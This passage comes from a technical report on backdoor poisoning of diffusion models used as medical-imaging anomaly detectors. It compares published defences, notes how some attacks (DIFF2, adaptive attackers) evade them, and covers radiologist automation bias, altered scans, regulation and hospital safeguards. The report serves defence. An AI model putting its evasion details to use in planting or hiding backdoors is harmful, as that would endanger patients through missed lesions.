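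| VillanDiffusion, latent model | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Elijah's λ may partly explain its failures against VillanDiffusion. It is set to 0.5, which matches the shift that BadDiffusion creates, but VillanDiffusion's shift is about twice as large when the attacker trains for deterministic samplers. This mismatch doesn't explain why Elijah detected all of these models in its own tests, so the results may also depend on how each team trained them.

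Once *Diff-Cleanse* has a likely trigger, it removes the channels (groups of features inside the network) that matter most for triggered images and least for clean ones. Removing 1% to 2% of the channels was enough to disable the backdoor. The method then fine-tunes the network, using the original network's output on clean images as a guide. The FID rose by about 3 to 4 points. A general pruning method had to remove 7% to 13% of the channels to disable the backdoor, and the FID rose by 4 to 8 points.

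### Monitoring the noise predictions

*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) proposes a defence for text-to-image models that does not require access to the weights. At each denoising step, it calculates the mean squared difference between the network's noise predictions at that step and the next. This difference is stable for ordinary prompts but can jump at some steps when a trigger pulls the image towards the attacker's target.

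At each step, the defender records the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of this difference across 500 clean prompts. The defender flags a prompt as suspicious if its difference exceeds μ_t + k_t·σ_t at any step. The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5, at steps where clean predictions vary a lot, to 6, where they vary little. A single low multiplier would cause many false alarms, because a clean prompt could exceed the threshold at any of the steps.

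A second method repairs the model. It takes one prompt that activated the backdoor, has a language model write 100 variations, and uses another image generator to generate a matching image for each. It then trains the suspect model on those images, but only at the steps where the predictions were abnormal. This reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 84.9% to 1.5%, with about three minutes of training per model.

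The paper reports only mild damage to image quality, and the average FID on clean prompts barely changed, from 42.9 to 42.4. But image quality worsened for three of the four attacks, where FID rose by 4 to 8 points. The average stayed level because FID fell by 20 points for the fourth attack, which had badly damaged the model before the defence.

An attacker who knows about the defence can train the backdoored model to keep its successive predictions similar. In experiments, this made detection less accurate but also significantly reduced image quality. Even without such an attacker, detection got much worse when the clean prompts and the tested prompts used different settings for how strongly the text guides the image. A hospital would similarly need a new baseline whenever it changed the detector's sampler or noise level.

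### Comparing repeated outputs

UFID, a defence from 2024, needs no access to the model's internals. It makes small random changes to an input and generates an image from each version. Ordinary inputs should give varied images, while an input containing a trigger may keep producing the same target image. The defender typically has to generate four images for every input, which takes about four times as long as generating one.

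*Backdoor Sentinel* compares UFID with its own detector on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of prompts each detector correctly identified as clean or triggered.

| Attack | UFID | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 91.9% | 96.2% |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 50.9% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 58.9% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | 54.2% | 74.4% |
| Personalised backdoor | 66.7% | 74.9% |
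| Average | 64.5% | 86.1% |

UFID works well against VillanDiffusion, whose outputs are very similar. It does little better than guessing against BadT2I and EvilEdit, which usually change only part of the image and leave the rest varied. An attack that hides a lesion would also leave most of the image unchanged. Backdoor Sentinel does better, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of the prompts in the two hardest cases. On the larger model SDXL, its average accuracy over four attacks was 78.5%.

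### Attacks and defences under common conditions

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reran nine attacks and four defences in a shared benchmark. The benchmark includes Elijah and TERD but not DADet, Diff-Cleanse, UFID or Backdoor Sentinel.

The table shows how Elijah performed on CIFAR-10 models with a 10% poison rate and a cartoon cat as the target. The error is the mean squared error between the output and the cat image, so a successful defence should raise it. The figures after the defence are the original scores plus the reported changes.

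| Attack | Error before | Error after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.36 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.16 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.11 | 19.7 | 31.4 |
| Invisible Backdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 | 58.2 | 18.9 |

Elijah clearly worked against BadDiffusion, the oldest of the four attacks. It had little effect against TrojDiff and made clean images much worse, although An and colleagues reported that it removed the backdoor completely with almost no loss of clean image quality. Some of this difference may be due to how success was measured, since An and colleagues counted an attack as failed once the error passed a fixed threshold.

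The result for Invisible Backdoor is the most worrying. Elijah did not weaken the backdoor at all, but its fine-tuning repaired the damage the attack had done to clean images. A defender who looked only at image quality would have concluded that the defence had worked.

TERD distinguished triggered noise from clean noise without error for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Lin and colleagues did not test it on Invisible Backdoor, and TERD has since failed against UIBDiffusion, so the perfect score applies only to older triggers.

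The defences for text-to-image models did worse. T2IShield looks for triggers in the way a model connects words to parts of an image, then edits the model to remove them. Against five attacks that replaced a dog with a cat, it reduced the success rate to zero, but the models' score for following ordinary prompts also fell to zero each time. Either the edited models no longer produced usable images, or the evaluation was faulty. Another defence replaced words in the prompt with synonyms. It weakened two of the attacks but raised the success rate of a third from 40.3% to 83.3%.

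The attacks were also less reliable than in their original papers. With half of the training images poisoned and 50 epochs of training on 256 × 256 faces, BadDiffusion's error was 0.26 and VillanDiffusion's was 0.35, so neither produced the target well. Pan and colleagues' attack, which poisons only the data, succeeded 34.1% of the time with detailed captions and badly damaged the model (FID 105). This result is mildly reassuring about people who can only contribute data, but the benchmark does not include DIFF2, which also worked by poisoning the data alone.

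### Which of these could protect an anomaly detector?

Diff-Cleanse, UFID and the final stage of Elijah all check for unusually similar outputs. If a backdoor returns each scan unchanged, the outputs for different patients vary as much as their scans do. Comparing repeated reconstructions of one patient's scan doesn't help either, because they start from the same partly noised scan and should be similar even in a clean detector.

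Elijah searches for a trigger that shifts the network's predictions in a particular way. DIFF2's trigger does not cause this shift, because DIFF2 trains the network to predict only the random noise and to leave the trigger in the image. Elijah also searches at step 1,000, whereas DIFF2 trains its backdoor only on the first 300 steps. A hospital could move the search to the detector's own noise level, but the search would still depend on a shift that the trigger does not cause.

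Monitoring the noise predictions is more promising, because a detector that denoises step by step already produces them. However, a backdoor that preserves a lesion might make them steadier, so an alarm set for unusually high values would miss it. Pinaya and colleagues' detector finds lesions because the model's denoising steps depart from normal while it removes them, and that departure would shrink if the backdoor stopped the removal. The method also can't be used on detectors that reconstruct the scan in a single pass.

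Other simple defences look no better. Clipping the estimated image at each step failed against most VillanDiffusion backdoors, and it would be unlikely to stop a model from reproducing a scan, because a faithful copy would already be within the valid range. Most of the countermeasures that Li and colleagues tried against DIFF2 also failed or reduced accuracy too much.

The repair methods may transfer better than the detection methods. A hospital that suspects a particular mark acts as a trigger could add the mark and an artificial lesion to healthy scans it trusts, then train the detector to restore the healthy tissue and keep the mark. This resembles Elijah's removal step, which trains the network to respond to a triggered input as it would to a clean one. The hospital could also use the same scans to find and prune the channels that respond most to the mark.

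To find an unknown trigger, the hospital could adapt the search to look for a faint pattern that, when added to many scans with artificial lesions, makes the lesions disappear from the anomaly map. Such patterns probably exist for clean detectors too, since small calculated changes can mislead most networks. The hospital would therefore have to compare the result with those from detectors it trusts, and suspect the model only if an unusually weak pattern was enough to hide the lesions. Nobody appears to have tried this.

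### Three untested checks

The following proposed checks test directly for missed lesions. They are based on the earlier calculations, and no one appears to have tried them on a poisoned diffusion detector.

To test the detector, the hospital would add artificial lesions to healthy scans and record which ones the detector missed. Because the hospital knows where each lesion is, it would not need experts to outline them.

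The earlier worked example can be used to estimate how many test lesions this would take. There, the ideal denoiser copied a planted lesion of 100 pixels if the patient's lesion shared at least 78 of them. If both are squares of 10 × 10 pixels, a test lesion one pixel off both horizontally and vertically still shares 81. With test lesions placed every three pixels in both directions, one would therefore be close enough to a planted lesion anywhere in the slice. A slice of 100 × 100 pixels would need just under 1,000 positions, and a scan of 78 slices about 75,000. At the speed of Pinaya and colleagues' fastest detector, testing them all would take about two and a half hours for one size and brightness of lesion.

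Real networks may copy lesions that match less closely, so a coarser search might be enough. But the check would miss a backdoor whose trigger didn't appear in the test scans. The hospital should at least include scans with the marks, borders and scanner types it sees in practice, and compare results for the same lesion with and without each mark.

A hospital could test for poisoning by reconstructing the same scan at several noise levels. In the worked example, the ideal denoiser copied the planted lesion at ᾱ = 0.5 and removed it at ᾱ = 0.1. A clean network also copies lesions when the noise is low, so the hospital would have to compare lesions of the same size and contrast. If lesions of one shape or in one location kept surviving at noise levels where similar lesions disappeared, the training data might contain something like them. High noise causes false alarms, but these matter less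 in a test where the hospital already knows what the scan contains.

Repeating the reconstruction at one noise level might also help. In the same example, about 13% of noise draws favoured the healthy scans, so ten runs would have about a 75% chance of flagging the lesion at least once. Repetition would help less against a strong trigger. Li and colleagues' attack still worked against a vote over thousands of noisy copies, and a large, bright mark can remain visible even at ᾱ = 0.1.

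If three hospitals each supplied training scans, a developer could train one detector on each hospital's data and run all three on the same test scans. A lesion planted by one hospital would affect only one detector. Taking the median of the three anomaly values at each pixel would then limit the damage, much as the median did with one corrupt centre in Raggio and colleagues' experiment.

This works only if the training sets do not overlap. If developers trained each detector on scans from two of the three hospitals to give it more data, two of the detectors would be trained on the corrupt hospital's scans, and the middle value could be wrong. The clean detector's output would still differ from the other two, so developers should investigate disagreements even when most of the detectors agree.

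One reason to expect clean models to agree is that networks trained on separate halves of a dataset often generate almost the same images. That depends on having enough data, however, and a detector trained on one hospital's scans is more likely to memorise them. Differences between scanners would also cause disagreements. Testing all the detectors on the same scans, before and after inserting a lesion, would help separate these differences from a failure to detect the lesion. The comparison would be uninformative if all three detectors started from the same backdoored model or were trained on the same corrupted public dataset.

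## Effects on diagnosis and safeguards in hospitals

A poisoned detector affects patients only through what hospital staff do with its output. If it misses a lesion, the diagnosis might be delayed by a few hours in a hospital where a radiologist still reads every scan, but the disease might go untreated in a hospital where some scans are not read by a radiologist. No one appears to have measured these effects with a poisoned model. The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave radiologists altered scans or wrong AI advice.

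### When AI orders the reading queue

Triage software checks each new scan and moves suspicious ones to the front of the queue. If a radiologist still reads every scan, the main harm when the software misses a lesion is delay.

Suppose one radiologist reads 10 scans an hour, new scans arrive at the same rate, and 30 unflagged scans are waiting. The radiologist reads flagged scans almost at once. If the detector misses a lesion, that scan joins the back of the queue, and later flagged scans move ahead of it. With 10% of new scans flagged, the missed scan waits about 3 hours 20 minutes, compared with 3 hours without AI. A wait that long could rule out some treatments for a stroke patient.

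False lesions mostly harm other patients, by delaying the reading of their scans. If false alarms raised the share of flagged scans to 40%, an unflagged scan would wait five hours.

The department would probably notice within a day if the share of scans flagged jumped from 10% to 40%, but it would not notice one missing flag. The technologist could catch the missed lesion first, since they may see something alarming during the scan and phone the radiologist. Otherwise, detection depends on the radiologist reaching the scan and reading it as carefully as a flagged one.

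Using triage software to rule out disease removes this protection. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises against using triage software for diagnosis unless the practice has made an informed decision to do so. If a hospital let a poisoned detector clear scans without a human reading them, a lesion it missed might go unnoticed until the patient got worse or had another scan.

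### When AI marks regions for a radiologist

In the other common workflow, the radiologist sees the scan with the detector's marks on it. A poisoned detector doesn't change the scan, so a lesion it misses is still visible. The radiologist is most likely to catch it by reading the scan before turning the marks on. Comparing the scan with earlier ones may also help, and a referring doctor may notice that the report doesn't fit the patient's symptoms.

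A false mark can lead to another scan or a biopsy, but the radiologist can dismiss it, for example because a scan from five years ago shows the same feature and it hasn't changed.

Software that uses a diffusion detector can offer one more check by displaying the pseudo-healthy reconstruction beside the scan. If a backdoor has made the model copy the lesion, the lesion will appear in an image that is supposed to show healthy anatomy. A radiologist who sees it there knows that the detector has failed on this patient, but not whether a backdoor is the cause, because clean detectors sometimes copy lesions too. Radiologists can't make this check if the interface shows only the anomaly map.

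### How wrong advice changes a reading

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the X-rays first without AI results, then three times with results that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of these results wrong (8 false alarms and 4 missed abnormalities). The table shows how often the radiologists made the corresponding error on those 12 cases.

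| Condition | Missed abnormality | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, which radiologists believed would stay on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, which they believed would be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with a box around any suspicious region | 20.7% | 80.5% |

False reassurance made the radiologists miss abnormalities that they almost always found on their own. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only four such cases, but the increase in misses is large. The box seems to have reduced these misses, perhaps because a result without a box is easier to question when other results have one.

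Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from AI. Radiologists at every experience level gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, this fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

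These experiments gave radiologists wrong advice, but neither used a poisoned model or a diffusion detector. They are still the best guide to the marking workflow, because the radiologists had genuine scans and misleading output, as they would with a poisoned detector. A backdoor could do more harm. Bernstein and colleagues' readers saw wrong results on 13% of the X-rays, which gave them some reason for doubt. If the detector had failed only when a rare trigger was present, they might have come to trust it over months of use.

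### Altered and synthetic scans

Someone who can alter a patient's scan may not need a backdoor. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues trained a generative network to add or remove cancerous nodules in lung CT scans. They also intercepted scans at a hospital, with its permission, by attaching a small device to its network.

Three radiologists then diagnosed 70 altered and 30 authentic scans without knowing about the attack. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added nodule and judged 94% of those with a removed nodule to be healthy. After learning of the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added nodules and 87% of those with removed ones. Removals were harder to spot than additions after the warning because they leave nothing suspicious to examine.

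In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) tested 17 radiologists from 12 centres on 264 X-rays, half real and half wholly synthetic. When the radiologists didn't know the purpose of the study, only 41% spontaneously noticed that some images were artificial. Once they knew, they distinguished real images from ones generated by ChatGPT with an average accuracy of 75%. On chest X-rays from RoentGen, a diffusion model, individual accuracy ranged from 62% to 78%.

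These results are weak evidence of how often a poisoned detector would cause a radiologist to miss a lesion, because CT-GAN removed the visible signs of the lesion from the scan, while a poisoned detector leaves them in place. The results are more relevant to screening training data. A developer who asks radiologists to check a "healthy" training set cannot expect them to recognise a skilfully altered scan, and even forewarned reviewers would miss many synthetic scans.

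Software may detect tampered scans better than people do. *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (2024) trains a diffusion model on real scans and uses it to check suspect ones. The method treats the suspect image as if it were already slightly noisy and runs a single denoising step, without adding noise first. This step tends to remove the fine patterns left by a generative model, so a large change suggests tampering. The test used lung CT and breast MRI scans in which CT-GAN or fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion had added or removed tumours. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

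| Alteration | Back-in-Time Diffusion, larger model | Best of eight other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Added to MRI, Stable Diffusion | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Added to CT, Stable Diffusion | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Added to CT, CT-GAN | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Removed from MRI, Stable Diffusion | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Removed from CT, Stable Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Removed from CT, CT-GAN | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The paper's headline average for removed tumours is 0.96, which appears to leave out CT-GAN and to use the better of two model sizes for each of the other datasets. The larger model averaged 0.80 over all three kinds of removal. It did little better than chance on CT-GAN removals, apparently because CT-GAN adds noise that masks its traces.

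The method also examines a small patch around a suspected location, and a hospital would not know where to look. Even if it did, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. On the MRI sets, with the threshold set so that both error rates are equal, the method misses about 8% of altered scans and flags about 8% of unaltered ones. If one scan in 10,000 had been altered, the hospital would probably detect it but would also get about 800 false alarms.

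Another detector in the comparison, which adds noise and then removes it much as an ordinary anomaly detector does, had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.63. *Back-in-Time Diffusion* attributes these low scores to the noise covering up traces of tampering, so a hospital cannot assume that its lesion detector will also detect tampering. No one appears to have tested whether Back-in-Time Diffusion can detect a backdoor trigger.

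### Recorded incidents

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a medical imaging model in clinical use. Hospitals are often attacked, but the recorded attacks have been of other kinds.

Health Imaging's *Imaging AI adds value to patient data* describes a framework from Cleveland Clinic researchers that sorts the risks of imaging AI into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Data theft breaches confidentiality, as in a hack of Radiology Associates of Richmond that affected more than 1.4 million people, according to AuntMinnie's *Cybersecurity* page. Ransomware mainly threatens availability, because staff can't open scans or run software. Poisoning damages integrity, because the system keeps running but gives wrong answers.

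According to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), healthcare providers in the EU had at least 289 cybersecurity incidents in 2024, and ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of those that disrupted care. For 2025, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations. These counts show that attackers get into hospital systems, which some of the attacks in earlier sections require, but they don't measure how often anyone has tampered with a model.

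The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. In the same article, Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), notes that no data have been published on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. Ransomware gangs announce themselves, but a hospital whose detector missed a few lesions would probably blame ordinary error. On the other hand, it is much less obvious how criminals would make money from poisoning a detector than from ransomware.

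### How far the hypothetical scenarios can be trusted

Abtahi and colleagues fill this gap with eight hypothetical attacks. In one, the pneumonia example from the first section, the insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to a hospital's image archive, and the hospital retrains the detector on a million images that include them. In another, an attacker adds 1,000 to 2,000 samples to the training data of a commercial medical model that 50 to 200 institutions then use.

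The scenarios are useful for planning because they identify who would have access and which records might reveal an attack, but they don't show how likely an attack is. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in each of the eight scenarios as high, medium or low. They reserve "high" for scenarios directly supported by experiments relevant to healthcare, and none receives that rating. They estimate that an attack would typically stay hidden for 6 to 12 months, and sometimes for years, but these estimates are expert judgement.

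Their claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough regardless of dataset size also has uneven support. For convolutional networks, the main citation is BadNets, which used handwritten digits and traffic signs. For vision transformers, the main citation is a 2018 paper, published two years before that type of network appeared, though a supplement lists further sources. The most direct evidence that the number of samples needed stays nearly constant comes from language models.

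Theory gives a reason to doubt that the rule carries over to diffusion detectors. In the ideal denoiser described earlier, the planted lesion's influence depends on the logarithm of its share of the training set, not on the number of copies. Even a small share can be enough. With 250 planted scans in a million, and the same 100-pixel lesion as before, the log-odds at ᾱ = 0.5 are 12.5 − 8.3 = 4.2, so the lesion gets about 98.5% of the weight. At ᾱ = 0.1 it gets about 0.1%. The ideal model therefore supports the warning about large datasets at moderate noise, but for a different reason, and the noise level matters more than the number of planted scans.

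Abtahi and colleagues propose a defence called MEDLEY, a framework that monitors disagreement between models. For the pneumonia detector, a hospital would run the current version alongside the previous two and models from other vendors. It would first record how often they normally disagree, then look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreement for one group of patients. Radiologists would review those patterns instead of every disagreement.

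If one vendor's model produces different outputs from all the others, the framework treats this as a sign of tampering. If the models' outputs match one another but differ from those of their own earlier versions, this suggests a legitimate change, such as a new scanner. The second rule could mistake poisoning for a legitimate change if the hospital had retrained several models on the same poisoned archive.

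Diffusion detectors would also often give conflicting results even without an attack, because their accuracy on small lesions is low. Abtahi and colleagues describe the whole proposal as unvalidated and list its computing requirements, false alarms and burden on staff as open questions.

### What guidance and law require

*Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025) is a joint white paper from the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. According to Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity guidance*, its main advice is to combine administrative, physical and technical safeguards, rehearse the response to an attack, and keep training staff, because most successful attacks exploit human behaviour.

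The other document is a practice parameter on imaging AI. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) reports that the College's council approved it at its 2026 annual meeting. Under the parameter, each practice should set up a group to oversee AI, keep an inventory of versions, test software on local data, monitor it and plan for outages. The parameter applies to both commercial models and those that practices develop themselves, and it recommends extra oversight for models that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate. It covers cybersecurity in general terms but has no specific test for poisoning. It is advisory, and its preamble warns against treating it as a legal standard of care.

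US law puts firmer duties on manufacturers. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, makers of devices that can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components, and must maintain processes for keeping the devices secure. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025) recommends measures including protection of code and data against tampering, and logs that help investigate an attack. The list of software components would reveal outdated libraries but not lesions planted in the training scans.

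The FDA addressed poisoning more directly in a 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which lists it among the threats AI devices may face. Abtahi and colleagues argue that regulators should go further and require devices to be tested for resistance to poisoning before they reach the market.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. It names attacks on training data and pretrained components, and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to them where appropriate. A diagnostic detector will usually count as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it.

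These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 amended the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, they apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 15 also doesn't specify which tests are sufficient. Technical standards are supposed to provide that detail, but according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, only one, on quality management, had been published. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes a pending proposal to move the AI requirements for medical devices into device law.

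### Safeguards a hospital can use now

**Data provenance.** For every training scan, the developer should record which institution and scanner it came from, who added it, when, and why someone judged it healthy. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, would reveal any later change, but not poisoning that happened before the scan arrived. The record is most useful after a suspicious miss, when the developer can look for similar lesions in the training set, trace them to a contributor and retrain without that contributor's scans.

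To protect privacy, the practice parameter recommends removing patients' identities from training and testing data whenever feasible, but this can also remove the information needed to trace a scan to its source. A contributor could keep the key that links each anonymous scan to its original. Abtahi and colleagues consider the legal constraints on this kind of checking substantial but surmountable.

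A hospital that buys a detector will rarely see the scans used to train it. The hospital can ask for a summary of the training data, which the American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to provide, and for records of where the data came from.

A digital signature on a model file shows who released it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature should cover the weights, the noise level, the detection threshold and the code that generates the noise, because changing any of these could hide a lesion. The FDA's guidance recommends that devices refuse updates without a valid signature. Checking signatures stops someone from swapping the model inside the hospital, but it doesn't protect against a publisher who signs a backdoored or poisoned model, knowingly or not.

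A hospital can also keep a few reference scans and run them through the model every night with the same random noise. On the same hardware and software, the anomaly maps should match the stored ones almost exactly. A larger difference would mean something had changed, whether through an attack or an unannounced update.

**Acceptance tests.** Under the practice parameter, tests should use local scans from a range of machines, with the required performance agreed beforehand. An ordinary sample could easily miss a backdoor. If the trigger is a mark that appears on 1% of scans, a random test set of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no marked scans, and would probably contain only one to three. The artificial-lesion tests proposed in the previous section, with common marks added, would help find such backdoors. Some test scans should stay secret from the vendor so that nobody can tune the detector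 to pass.

The American College of Radiology recommends tracking accuracy by subgroup and logging when radiologists accept or override the AI. Subgroups matter because a backdoor may barely change average accuracy. Suppose a detector finds 80% of lesions, a hospital sees 500 patients with lesions in a year, and a trigger on 1% of those scans hides every lesion. Overall detection falls from 80% to 79.2%, which is within the yearly variation of about 1.8 percentage points. But the detector misses all five lesions on scans with the trigger, which would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 times.

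Someone still has to record the mark, and a miss is logged only if a person finds the lesion. Radiologists may have missed the same lesions as the AI, so the log should include later diagnoses from biopsies and follow-up scans. In the triage workflow, the department should also log lesions that radiologists find on unflagged scans, and the length of the delay.

Small hospitals may see too few cases to find a pattern. A shared registry such as the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI could pool their cases if hospitals report the model version and enough detail about the scans.

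Under the practice parameter, practices should define when they would return to an earlier version and who has the authority to take an AI system offline. If poisoning is suspected, the earlier version is safe only if its training data did not include the suspect scans. The hospital should therefore keep each version with its settings and a list of its training sources. The hospital also needs a valid signature for the older version, because the FDA's guidance recommends blocking unauthorised downgrades, which attackers can use to bring back old weaknesses.

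If no earlier version is trustworthy, the department has to work without the detector. The American College of Radiology already recommends that staff train for this, since ordinary outages call for the same plan. Radiologists can go back to reading images by arrival time and clinical urgency, without the detector's marks.

The hospital must then find the patients whom the suspect version may have harmed. This requires a log of every scan processed, with the version, output and random seed, so that investigators can reproduce the result. Radiologists could start with scans that the suspect version left unmarked but that a detector trained on different data now flags. If the hospital had used the suspect version to clear scans without a human reading, radiologists would need to read all of those scans.
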